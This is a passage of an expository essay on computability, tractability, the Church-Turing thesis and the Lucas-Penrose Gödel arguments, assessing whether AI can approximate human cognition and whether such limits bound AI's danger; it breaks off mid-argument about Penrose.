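# Computability, Tractability and Whether AI Can Approximate Human Cognition

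## What it would mean for a machine to approximate human thought

Whether a computer could do everything a human mind does is a question in philosophy, mathematical logic and computer science. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing set out a theory of what machines can compute, and in 1950 he proposed a test for whether a machine thinks. Five years later four researchers wrote the proposal that gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name. Rapaport (2022) recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* that they started from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

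The conjecture has had opponents ever since. Many of them grant that computers can do impressive things but deny that computers can match the whole of human thought. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians have an insight that no computer can have. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers cannot feasibly train a human-like system from data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that nobody can obtain the mathematical models on which a generally intelligent system would have to run.

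### From a limit on machines to a limit on danger

These positions all fit one argument, which goes from a limit on what machines can do to a limit on the harm they can cause:

1. Some human ability lies beyond anything a computer can compute, even approximately.
2. AI systems do nothing but compute.
3. So AI systems can match human cognition only in part.
4. An AI system that endangered humanity would need the part that is missing.
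5. So the danger from AI has a bound.

Not everyone who defends the opening premise also argues for the conclusion about danger. Lucas and Penrose were arguing about the nature of the mind. Landgrebe and Smith defend both the premise and the conclusion. Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the subtitle of their book refers to artificial intelligence "without Fear". They offer their thesis as an answer to people who think mankind is building the tools of its own destruction.

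A machine that approximates human thought only in part could still be dangerous, unless the ability it lacks is one that a dangerous system would need. Suppose Penrose is right that no computer can share a mathematician's insight into the consistency of arithmetic. It would still take a separate argument to show that a machine needs this insight to break into a computer network.

The opening premise has a different problem, which is that "beyond anything a computer can compute" can describe several different situations. We need a few definitions to tell them apart.

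### Computable functions and the halting problem

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of instructions that ends with the job done. Each instruction is clear enough to follow without judgement and takes a finite time. Turing made the idea exact by imagining a very simple machine. It has a paper tape, as long as the job requires, with one symbol on each square, and a head that sits over one square at a time. At each step, a finite table of rules uses the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state to determine which symbol the head writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and whether the machine changes state or stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes Turing's 1948 claim that such machines can do anything one could call "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical".

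In mathematics, a function pairs every input with exactly one output. It is computable if some Turing machine, given any of the inputs, stops after finitely many steps with the right output on its tape. This definition sets no limit on time or memory, and some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. Computability also doesn't depend on hardware. Rapaport notes that any machine-learning algorithm can be written as a program for a Turing machine, and Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, adds that quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as ordinary ones, though they may compute some of them much faster. This is why few people dispute the premise that AI systems only compute.

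Some functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that keeps adding one runs forever. Running a program is not enough to decide the question, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a short proof that no program solves the halting problem, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to build another program, q. Because programs are strings of symbols, q can take any program p as its input. It first runs H to find out whether p would halt if given its own text. If H answers yes, q loops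 forever, and if H answers no, q stops. Now consider what happens when q runs on its own text. If q halts, H must have answered no, meaning that q does not halt. If q does not halt, H must have answered yes, meaning that q halts. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so H cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper doesn't even contain the word "halt". Turing did prove there that no program can decide whether another program will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis first used the name "halting problem" in 1958.

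The theorem shows that no single program can correctly tell, in every case, whether a program halts, but some programs are right about a great many cases. The theorem also does not show that people can do better than computers. One can write a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops if it finds one. Anybody who could always tell whether such programs halt could settle any conjecture of this kind, which mathematicians cannot do. The argument's opening premise requires something that people can do and computers cannot, but the halting problem shows only that there is something computers cannot do.

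### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Most problems of practical interest are computable, so the important question is how long the computation takes. Computer scientists measure this by counting steps as the length of the input, n, grows. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never grows faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. They call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time method. With exponential growth, by contrast, each extra symbol of input multiplies the number of steps. The table below assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

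| Input length n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 millionths of a second | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 64,000 | 64 millionths of a second | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 216,000 | 0.2 thousandths of a second | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 36 years |
| 80 | 512,000 | 0.5 thousandths of a second | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 38 million years |

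Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish the exponential job for n = 60 in about two weeks, but n = 70 would again take about 37 years.

Factoring a number by testing every smaller number as a divisor takes exponential time, because the number of tests grows with the number itself, while the input is only as long as the written numeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a 60-digit binary numeral can stand for a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. At one test a second, factoring such a number this way could take longer than the universe has existed.

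The line between polynomial and exponential is partly a convention. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be far quicker than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second is polynomial. He defends the convention by arguing that the methods people find rarely have running times like these.

Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only one look to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield, by translation, a fast method for every problem in NP. Two examples are deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring territories match, and deciding whether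 some route visits every station of a subway network exactly once.

Almost all specialists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, though nobody had proved this when Mole was writing in early 2025. NP-hardness is about the worst case, the hardest inputs of a given length, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people meet are easy.

### Four things "cannot" might mean

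These definitions let us separate four limits that writers on AI often treat as one. The test Turing proposed in 1950 is enough to show how they differ. To pass it, a machine must hold a typed conversation so well that a judge cannot distinguish it from a person.

Perhaps no program for the task exists, as with the halting problem. Penrose has this kind of limit in mind for mathematical insight. Aaronson argues that conversation has no such limit, because two people only ever exchange a finite amount of information, for which he generously allows 10²⁰ bits. In principle, a table could list every possible conversation up to that length and what a particular person would say next in each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a Turing machine could look up the answers in it. The same goes for any ability with a fixed limit on the length of the questions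 and the answers. Anyone who argues from uncomputability therefore has to treat the human ability as covering infinitely many cases, or appeal to something other than the answers people give.

A program that approximates human thought might exist but take too long to run or need too much memory. The giant table would need too much memory, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson considers the speculation that every program able to pass Turing's test would be about as inefficient. In 2011 he knew of no compelling evidence for this, and he thought trying to prove it was hopeless with the mathematics then available. Language models can now hold long conversations on existing hardware. This is some evidence against the speculation but does not refute it, because a program can converse well without being indistinguishable from a person.

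A fast program for simulating the brain might also exist that nobody could find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the idea that finding the program could take exponential resources even if the program itself ran quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues argue for a limit of this kind. They grant that cognition is computation, and hence that a suitable program exists, but offer a proof that finding one by learning from examples is NP-hard.

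Finally, the obstacle may be that the program has to embody an unobtainable model. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can get the equations, parameters and starting conditions for the brain's dynamics. They insist that their argument has nothing to do with speed or hardware, and they do not hold that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Their position differs more from van Rooij and colleagues' than it appears to. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that an imaginary engineer would fail even with perfect samples from a fixed distribution of human behaviour, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could sample such a distribution adequately.

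The distinctions matter because some of the four limits are much better supported than others. It is a theorem that no program solves the halting problem. An NP-hardness result is also a theorem, but it shows that a task is infeasible only in the worst case, and only if the common belief about NP-hard problems is correct. There is no comparable theorem for unobtainable models. Rapaport distinguishes a logical "cannot", where no method is possible, from an epistemic one, where nobody currently knows a method. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical kind but give evidence only for the epistemic kind.

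### Same answers, same method or same physics

A second ambiguity lies in the word "approximate", since one can approximate different things about a person.

A machine meets the least demanding standard if it gives the same responses as a person in the same situations, however it arrives at them. A stricter standard also requires it to use the same method. Rapaport calls the first "simulation" and the second "emulation". One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function, and emulates the other if it does so in the same way, using the same algorithm and perhaps even the same arrangement of data. Two programs that multiply numbers, one by the schoolbook method and one by a faster modern method, simulate each other without emulating each other. Aaronson's giant table would simulate a person's conversation perfectly without emulating the person at all. Rapaport treats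 the two words as ends of a spectrum, which seems right, because "the same algorithm" can mean the same broad strategy or the same sequence of elementary steps.

The strictest target is to reproduce the physical process, down to the neurons or below. Researchers who hope to reach AI this way call it "whole brain emulation". Landgrebe and Smith's book holds that something like this, emulating the whole human neurocognitive system in software, is the only route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can. Rapaport replies that hardly anyone in AI has this goal, and asks whose brain would be emulated, since there is no generic brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, and an artificial system only has to fall somewhere within that range.

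Whether the physics matters depends on what thinking is. A simulated hurricane does not get anybody wet, but a simulated addition of 2 and 3 is a real addition and produces 5. Rapaport holds that thought is like addition because it is information processing. Those who believe thought depends on the body's chemistry will consider it closer to the hurricane. This disagreement is mostly about whether the machine would truly think. For questions about what a machine could do in the world, including the harm it could do, it would be enough for its outputs to match a human's.

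### Human-like and human-level

A system judged only by its outputs can still be held to two standards. It is human-like if it behaves as people do, errors included, and human-level if it performs a task at least as well as people do. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, but a chess program can be human-level without being human-like.

Stockfish 18 was the strongest chess program as of October 2026, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). It examines millions of positions a second. Programs of this kind are vastly better than any human player, but they do not play like people, and even experienced players often find it hard to see why they choose one move over another. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov (2025) observes that engines able to defeat the best grandmasters still have trouble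 predicting the moves of ordinary players, who have their own styles and sometimes move irrationally.

Other chess programs are designed to play like people. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) discusses programs such as Maia and Allie, which learn to predict the move that a person of a given skill would make, whether or not it is the best one. Playing far above human level doesn't make a program human-like, and a program that perfectly imitated a weak player would be human-like even if it played worse than most club players.

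The two standards also call for different amounts of accuracy. Any departure from human behaviour counts as an error in a human-like system, even if it is an improvement. A human-level system only has to do as well as people, who are far from perfect. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers have never been that reliable, and that the two should be compared by their total numbers of serious accidents.

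Van Rooij and colleagues state their conclusion for cognition that is "human(-like or -level)", but the task in their proof is to reproduce human behaviour approximately. The result does not automatically carry over to systems that reach the same competence in another way, as Stockfish did in chess without playing like a person. This affects the premise that a dangerous AI would need whatever computers lack. If they lack only the likeness to human cognition, a machine could be dangerous without it.

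## The Church-Turing thesis and what it says about brains

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, is about what a person can calculate by following rules. A common argument that no human ability lies beyond computers is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. People who make this argument often cite the thesis to support the claim about simulation, but that claim is much broader than the thesis.

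### What Church and Turing claimed

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Church and Turing both wanted to show that no mechanical method could decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To do this, they needed to define a mechanical method exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce the result in finitely many steps, be something a person could carry out with only pencil and paper, and require no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could calculate by such a method.

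Turing supported the thesis by analysing how a person calculates. The person can recognise only finitely many symbols and see only a limited number of them at a time. The next step depends on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind", and only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. A finite table can therefore list the next step for every case, and a Turing machine can follow that table.

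Church had defined calculability differently, in terms of repeatedly substituting symbols in formulas, but his definition and Turing's cover exactly the same functions. So does every other definition that logicians have proposed since. This agreement is good evidence for the thesis but not conclusive, because the definitions could all share one mistake. The logician Kurt Gödel thought Turing had overlooked that a mind keeps developing, so that the number of its states might grow without limit. To refute the thesis, someone would have to find a function that people can calculate by rote but Turing machines cannot compute, and nobody has found one.

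### Why it does not follow that brains are computable

Turing's human calculator uses no insight, while the dispute about AI is largely about insight and other things people do without following rules. Several philosophers have missed this difference. John Searle wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Samuel Guttenplan wrote in 1994 that if mathematical relationships can describe how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, some Turing machine can mimic those relationships.

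The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, objects that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims like these. The halting problem is a counterexample to Guttenplan's version, because the relationship between a program and whether it halts is mathematically precise, but no Turing machine computes it. Searle's version covers anything that can be described precisely as a set of steps, but the dispute is over whether the brain works by steps that a clerk could carry out.

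Copeland calls the mistake the "Church-Turing fallacy", according to *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, a post on a philosophy blog. It is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes being astonished to find it in the printed version of their own entry on AI in a 2006 encyclopedia. According to the entry, if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

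The brain may still be computable, but anyone who thinks it is needs a different reason, most obviously one from physics.

### The physical thesis and Deutsch's principle

The physical Church-Turing thesis is that a computer can simulate any physical system. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions. The weakest covers only the functions that physical computing devices compute, a stronger one covers the behaviour of every physical system, and the strongest covers every physical fact about every system. The paper concludes that nobody knows whether any of them is true.

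The boldest version of the thesis is the hardest to defend. The quantum physicist Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no program can determine, for every material in a certain family of theoretical models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these models are artificial. Even if the result held for real materials, a computer might still be able to simulate any piece of one from moment to moment. A brain simulation would only need to reproduce the brain's behaviour to any chosen accuracy.

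The British physicist David Deutsch proposed the best-known physical version of the thesis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). It states that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised in a finite way. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. Working by finite means requires that only a finite part of the computer changes at each step and that a finite rule governs the change.

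Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine cannot meet this standard if classical physics is true. Quantities such as position vary continuously in classical physics, so a system has as many possible states as there are real numbers. A Turing machine has infinitely many possible finite inputs, but far fewer than that. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, given the forces that physicists knew about. Copeland remarks that Deutsch did not prove this. Quantum computers cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't, so Deutsch's principle does not make any uncomputable function computable.

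The main support for the physical thesis is that physicists have never needed an uncomputable process to explain an observation. Turing's student Robin Gandy also proved that machines made of separate parts compute only what Turing machines can, given a lower limit on the size of the parts, an upper limit on the speed of signals between them, and a few other assumptions. His theorem does not apply to machines whose states vary continuously, and the brain may be one.

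No single experiment could refute the physical thesis, and Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy in this respect. Nobody could check that all of the infinitely many possible programs fail to simulate a given system. But a well-tested theory could contradict the thesis. Deutsch imagined a theory which predicts that some device can tell, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. Experimenters could test this theory by running programs on an ordinary computer and looking for one that halts after the device indicated it never would.

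*What does it mean for a system to compute?* raises the worry that nobody could ever confirm that a system had such powers. Deutsch had already answered that people trust calculators because they believe the physics behind the design, not because they have checked all the answers. This seems right, though people would have reason to trust the theory behind such a device only if its other predictions had been confirmed. *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) assumes only a narrow version of the thesis, for laboratory procedures, and accepts that a reproducible experiment whose results went systematically beyond Turing computation would refute it.

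### The extended thesis and quantum computers

The extended Church-Turing thesis is about speed. In computer scientist Andrew Yao's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if any device computes a function in T(n) steps for an input of length n, a Turing machine can compute it in at most T(n)ᵏ steps, for some fixed k. Any problem that is tractable for a physical device would then be tractable for a Turing machine.

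Ordinary computers of every design fit this pattern, but quantum computers probably do not. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, and nobody has published a comparably fast method for ordinary computers. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, report that specialists widely conjecture that the extended thesis is false. Refuting it conclusively would require a proof that quantum computers can solve some problem in polynomial time that ordinary computers cannot, as well as a quantum computer large enough to demonstrate the difference.

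Some physicists defend a weaker limit on speed. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) proposes that physicists adopt the axiom that no physical device can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Quantum computers are compatible with this if, as most specialists believe, they cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

The extended thesis would matter for AI if the brain were a quantum computer. An ordinary computer could then simulate the brain in principle, but the simulation might take exponentially long.

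### The argument from physics

With these distinctions in place, the reply that the brain is just another physical system becomes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. The physical laws that govern it are computable.
3. So a computer can simulate the brain to any precision.

Landgrebe and Smith describe a quantum version of this argument, which they reject. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after time t is its starting state multiplied by e^(−iHt/ħ). H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and the forces within it, and ħ is a constant of nature. Given H and the starting state, a quantum computer can compute the later state to any precision.

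Few of those involved deny that the brain is a physical system, and Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists. There is also a good physical reason to call it finite. Borsten and Kim use the Bekenstein bound, which limits how many distinguishable states can fit into a region of a given size and energy. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, the bound is around 10⁴² bits. The brain constantly exchanges energy and signals with the body and the outside world, so a simulation would have to include some of its surroundings or receive signals from outside. This makes the task bigger but still finite.

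The premise that the laws are computable is less secure. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. But the argument requires only that the processes in brains be computable. Even if matter near a black hole did something uncomputable, the argument would be unaffected unless brains did it too.

There are two reasons to doubt the premise. The first is a 1981 proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can produce uncomputable behaviour from a computable starting condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether their starting conditions are physically possible. The second reason is that quantum events may be truly random, in which case no program can generate the same sequence of outcomes. But a program can calculate the probabilities, and with a physical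 source of random numbers it can produce outcomes with the same statistics. Only an uncomputable process in brains would refute the premise outright, and Penrose proposes that there is one.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Small errors in a simulation can grow, so a simulated brain would soon diverge from the brain it copied. This hardly matters if the aim is to reproduce human abilities, since the simulation could still behave as the person might have. The memory required is a greater difficulty. An ordinary computer needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to store the exact quantum state of n two-state particles, and at n = 300 that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that the brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth, and a much coarser simulation might be enough, but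 the argument from physics does not establish that. It also does not address Landgrebe and Smith's main objection, that nobody could obtain H and the starting state.

The argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that some human ability is uncomputable, but not to claims that human abilities would take too long to compute, learn or model. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted. Deutsch's imaginary device suggests that a physical theory could also help to show this.

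### Machines that would compute the uncomputable

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes functions no Turing machine can. A simple example is a Turing machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, then a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It can solve the halting problem by running any program and reporting, after two seconds, whether the program stopped. No known physical device could keep halving the length of its steps.

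A more serious proposal relies on general relativity, in which time can pass at different rates on different paths. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, including those for certain rotating, charged black holes, a computer could run forever along one path while an observer who can receive its signals waits only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if it halts, so if no signal arrives in that time, the observer knows that the program never halts.

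Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. In the simplest case they analyse, an observer makes a computer seem faster by accelerating, so that less time passes for the observer than for the computer. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, the speed-up over a time τ is at most e^(πTτ), in units chosen to remove the physical constants. This allows enormous speed-ups but never the infinite one needed to solve the halting problem. Part of their wider case depends on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, but brains do not use black holes to compute in any case.

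### Infinite precision and noise

The hypercomputer that most resembles a brain is a neural network. In a 1994 paper, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag analyzed networks whose weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, can be any real numbers. Such networks compute only what Turing machines can if all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, but they can compute more if the weights can have infinitely many digits that follow no computable pattern.

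The extra power comes from answers stored in the weight's digits. Suppose we number all programs and define a binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network with exactly this number as a weight could solve the halting problem by reading off the right digit. But no training program could set the weight to this number, because no program can compute all its digits.

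Noise is a further obstacle. Suppose a network stores the number as the strength of an electrical signal. To read n binary digits, the signal has to be about 2ⁿ times as strong as the random fluctuations that heat causes. Energy grows with the square of the strength, so the energy required grows as 4ⁿ. In *Computational complexity versus physics*, Duda puts the minimum at (k_BT/2) × 4ⁿ, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Duda promotes two of the unconventional computing schemes that this working paper assesses, but the formula follows from standard physics. At body temperature, 50 digits would take about 2.7 billion joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and would need more than four years to use that much. A hundred digits would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 280,000 years.

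Starr (2026), in *A Single Ball on a Billiard Table Can Theoretically Perform Any Computation*, reports a result by the mathematicians Eva Miranda and Isaac Ramos that a ball bouncing around a specially shaped table can, in theory, carry out any computation. The ball can store the computation's memory only in its position and direction, so an arbitrarily long computation depends on ever finer differences in them. On a real table, though not in a computer game of billiards, the slightest vibration would destroy this information. Even the ideal ball can compute no more than a Turing machine, and a real one can compute much less.

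The same reasoning applies to analogue computers, which represent numbers by voltages or other continuous quantities. A digital computer cannot copy such a device perfectly, but it can use enough digits to make its errors smaller than the device's own noise. Neurons are noisy too, and simulation errors well below that noise would matter less than the noise itself. The brain's continuity is therefore a weak reason to think that computers cannot match it.

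### Interaction and analogue processes

Some cognitive scientists also object that a Turing machine gets all its input at the start, works alone and stops with an answer, whereas a person acts, sees what happens and acts again. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, list seven features that the standard Turing machine lacks, including interaction with the outside world, several processes running at once, continuous input, true randomness and the ability to examine its own workings.

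Petters and Jung argue that these features make a system more expressive, meaning it can represent processes and relations that a Turing machine cannot. They compare Turing machines to bricks and minds to houses. Even if all bricks are equivalent for building purposes, an architect learns little about houses from knowing this.

This may be good advice for anyone modelling the mind, but it does not reveal a limit on computers. Petters and Jung reject hypercomputation and accept that none of the seven features lets a system compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. Real computers already have most of the features. An operating system runs indefinitely, handles interruptions and manages many processes at once, and a robot's next input depends on its last action.

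### A recent claim that physics is not computable

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the physical thesis is false. They assume that a final theory of physics would be a finite, consistent list of axioms strong enough to include arithmetic. Gödel proved that any such list leaves some true statements unprovable, and Faizal and colleagues take these to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that no algorithm can capture all of physics, and hence that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. In support, they cite uncomputable questions already found in physics, including the one about energy gaps. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, welcomes the argument as important.

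Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse what one can prove about a system with what the system does. His example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which squares on a grid are "alive" at each step. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet any laptop can compute the next step. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that the universe's next state cannot be computed from its current one.

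Redden's reply looks decisive. Faizal and colleagues assert that unprovable statements correspond to physical facts such as the state of a black hole, but they do not derive this from any physical theory. The uncomputable questions they cite are about whole classes of systems, and a computer that could not answer them could still simulate each system. Their argument would also need a further step to apply to the brain, for which they use Lucas and Penrose's argument about mathematical insight.

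## Whether human mathematical insight is uncomputable

Lucas and Penrose use two theorems that Gödel published in 1931 to argue that people can do something no computer can. They claim that, for any program proposed as a model of the mind, people can see the truth of some mathematical statement that the program cannot prove.

### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, all precise enough that a computer can check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

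To prove this, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be read as statements about what a system proves. For any such system F, he could then construct an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". Suppose F did prove G. F could confirm by calculation that this proof exists, so it would also prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

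F can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Gödel's second theorem is therefore that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

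1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

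In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his original paper, Lucas (2003) explains why he did not use Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He chose Gödel's theorem because it raises the question of truth. The halting problem shows only a limit on what machines can do, whereas Gödel's proof seems to show people doing something machines cannot.

One response is to give the machine its Gödel sentence as a new axiom. Lucas replies that the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically must follow some finite rule, and the system that includes this rule has another Gödel sentence. The mathematician I. J. Good objected that people would eventually get stuck too. Continuing past infinitely many additions requires describing exactly how far the process has gone, and no single procedure supplies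 all the descriptions. Lucas gives no reason to think people can always find the next description.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. But Lucas conceded that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, just not every piece, and that the question it fails on is trivial. He also allowed that people might one day build something so complex that it had a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine. This doesn't apply to an ordinary computer, which remains equivalent to a Turing machine however complicated its program is.

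### Whether people know that they are consistent

The weakest premise is that a human mind can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people can prove only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person must also know that the machine is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But the machine in Lucas's argument is supposed to model the entire mind, and nobody could expect to tell by inspection whether such an enormous program was consistent.

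Lucas answers that a correct model of the mind must be consistent if the mind is. Gödel's second theorem prevents a machine from proving its own consistency, but he thinks a mind can reasonably assert its own on informal grounds. In his view, people have to assume they are consistent to think at all, and they resolve to remove any contradiction they find. This seems inadequate, because people can resolve to remove contradictions without knowing that there are none. Lucas himself mentions that the intuitive theory of sets seemed obvious until it turned out to be inconsistent. Engineers could also give a machine the same policy and informal confidence.

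In his reply *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley likened Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everybody else can see that it is true and say so. But nobody would conclude that Lucas had less insight than other people, because one can construct such a sentence for anyone.

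### Machines that make mistakes

Turing considered this kind of argument in his 1950 paper, well before Lucas published it. He remarked that people also get questions wrong, and that a person who answers a question that one machine cannot answer correctly has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas, who quotes the paper, replied that the issue was whether any single machine could be the same as a mind, not whether minds are superior, which is a fair answer to Turing's 1950 remark.

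Turing had already said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems place no such limit on a machine allowed to make mistakes. Lucas overlooks this possibility in his opening premise. A computer that simulated neurons would follow its rules exactly and might still output "7 × 8 = 54". Its outputs are distinct from the rules it runs on and need not be the theorems of any consistent system.

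Lucas objects to Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines, arguing that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people are selective about what they assert. He thinks that human contradictions are like occasional malfunctions, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

This last claim is doubtful. Suppose a machine adopts statements provisionally and drops those that lead to trouble. All the statements it ever adopts, taken together, may contradict one another, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. The statements it keeps forever might be consistent, but there may be no program that lists them, because it is never certain that the machine will keep a given statement. Lucas requires, in a footnote to his paper, that such a list be possible.

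### Penrose's two versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the argument to the whole community of mathematicians:

1. Suppose that mathematicians judge what is true by following an algorithm. Since they can convince one another, they must all be following equivalent ones.
2. This algorithm has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot establish.
3. Mathematicians who knew the algorithm and saw that it was sound, meaning that it endorses only truths, would see that its Gödel sentence is true.
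4. The algorithm cannot be too obscure for anyone to see that it is sound, because mathematicians can break their proofs down into simple and obvious steps.
5. So mathematicians do not judge truth by following an algorithm.

The claim that the algorithm cannot be obscure rests on confusing a proof with the brain process that recognises it. People can find every step of a proof obvious without knowing how they recognise it as valid, just as most English speakers can identify a grammatical sentence but cannot state the grammar rules they use.

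*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) begins with a more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians are not using an algorithm they know to be sound. Many of Penrose's critics could agree with that. He then gives a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a program. In outline:

1. Suppose that the statements a certain mathematician could ever firmly establish are exactly the theorems of a system F.
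2. The mathematician knows that whatever she firmly establishes is true. On the supposition that she is F, everything F proves is then true, and so is everything that follows from F together with the statement "I am F". Call this larger system F′.
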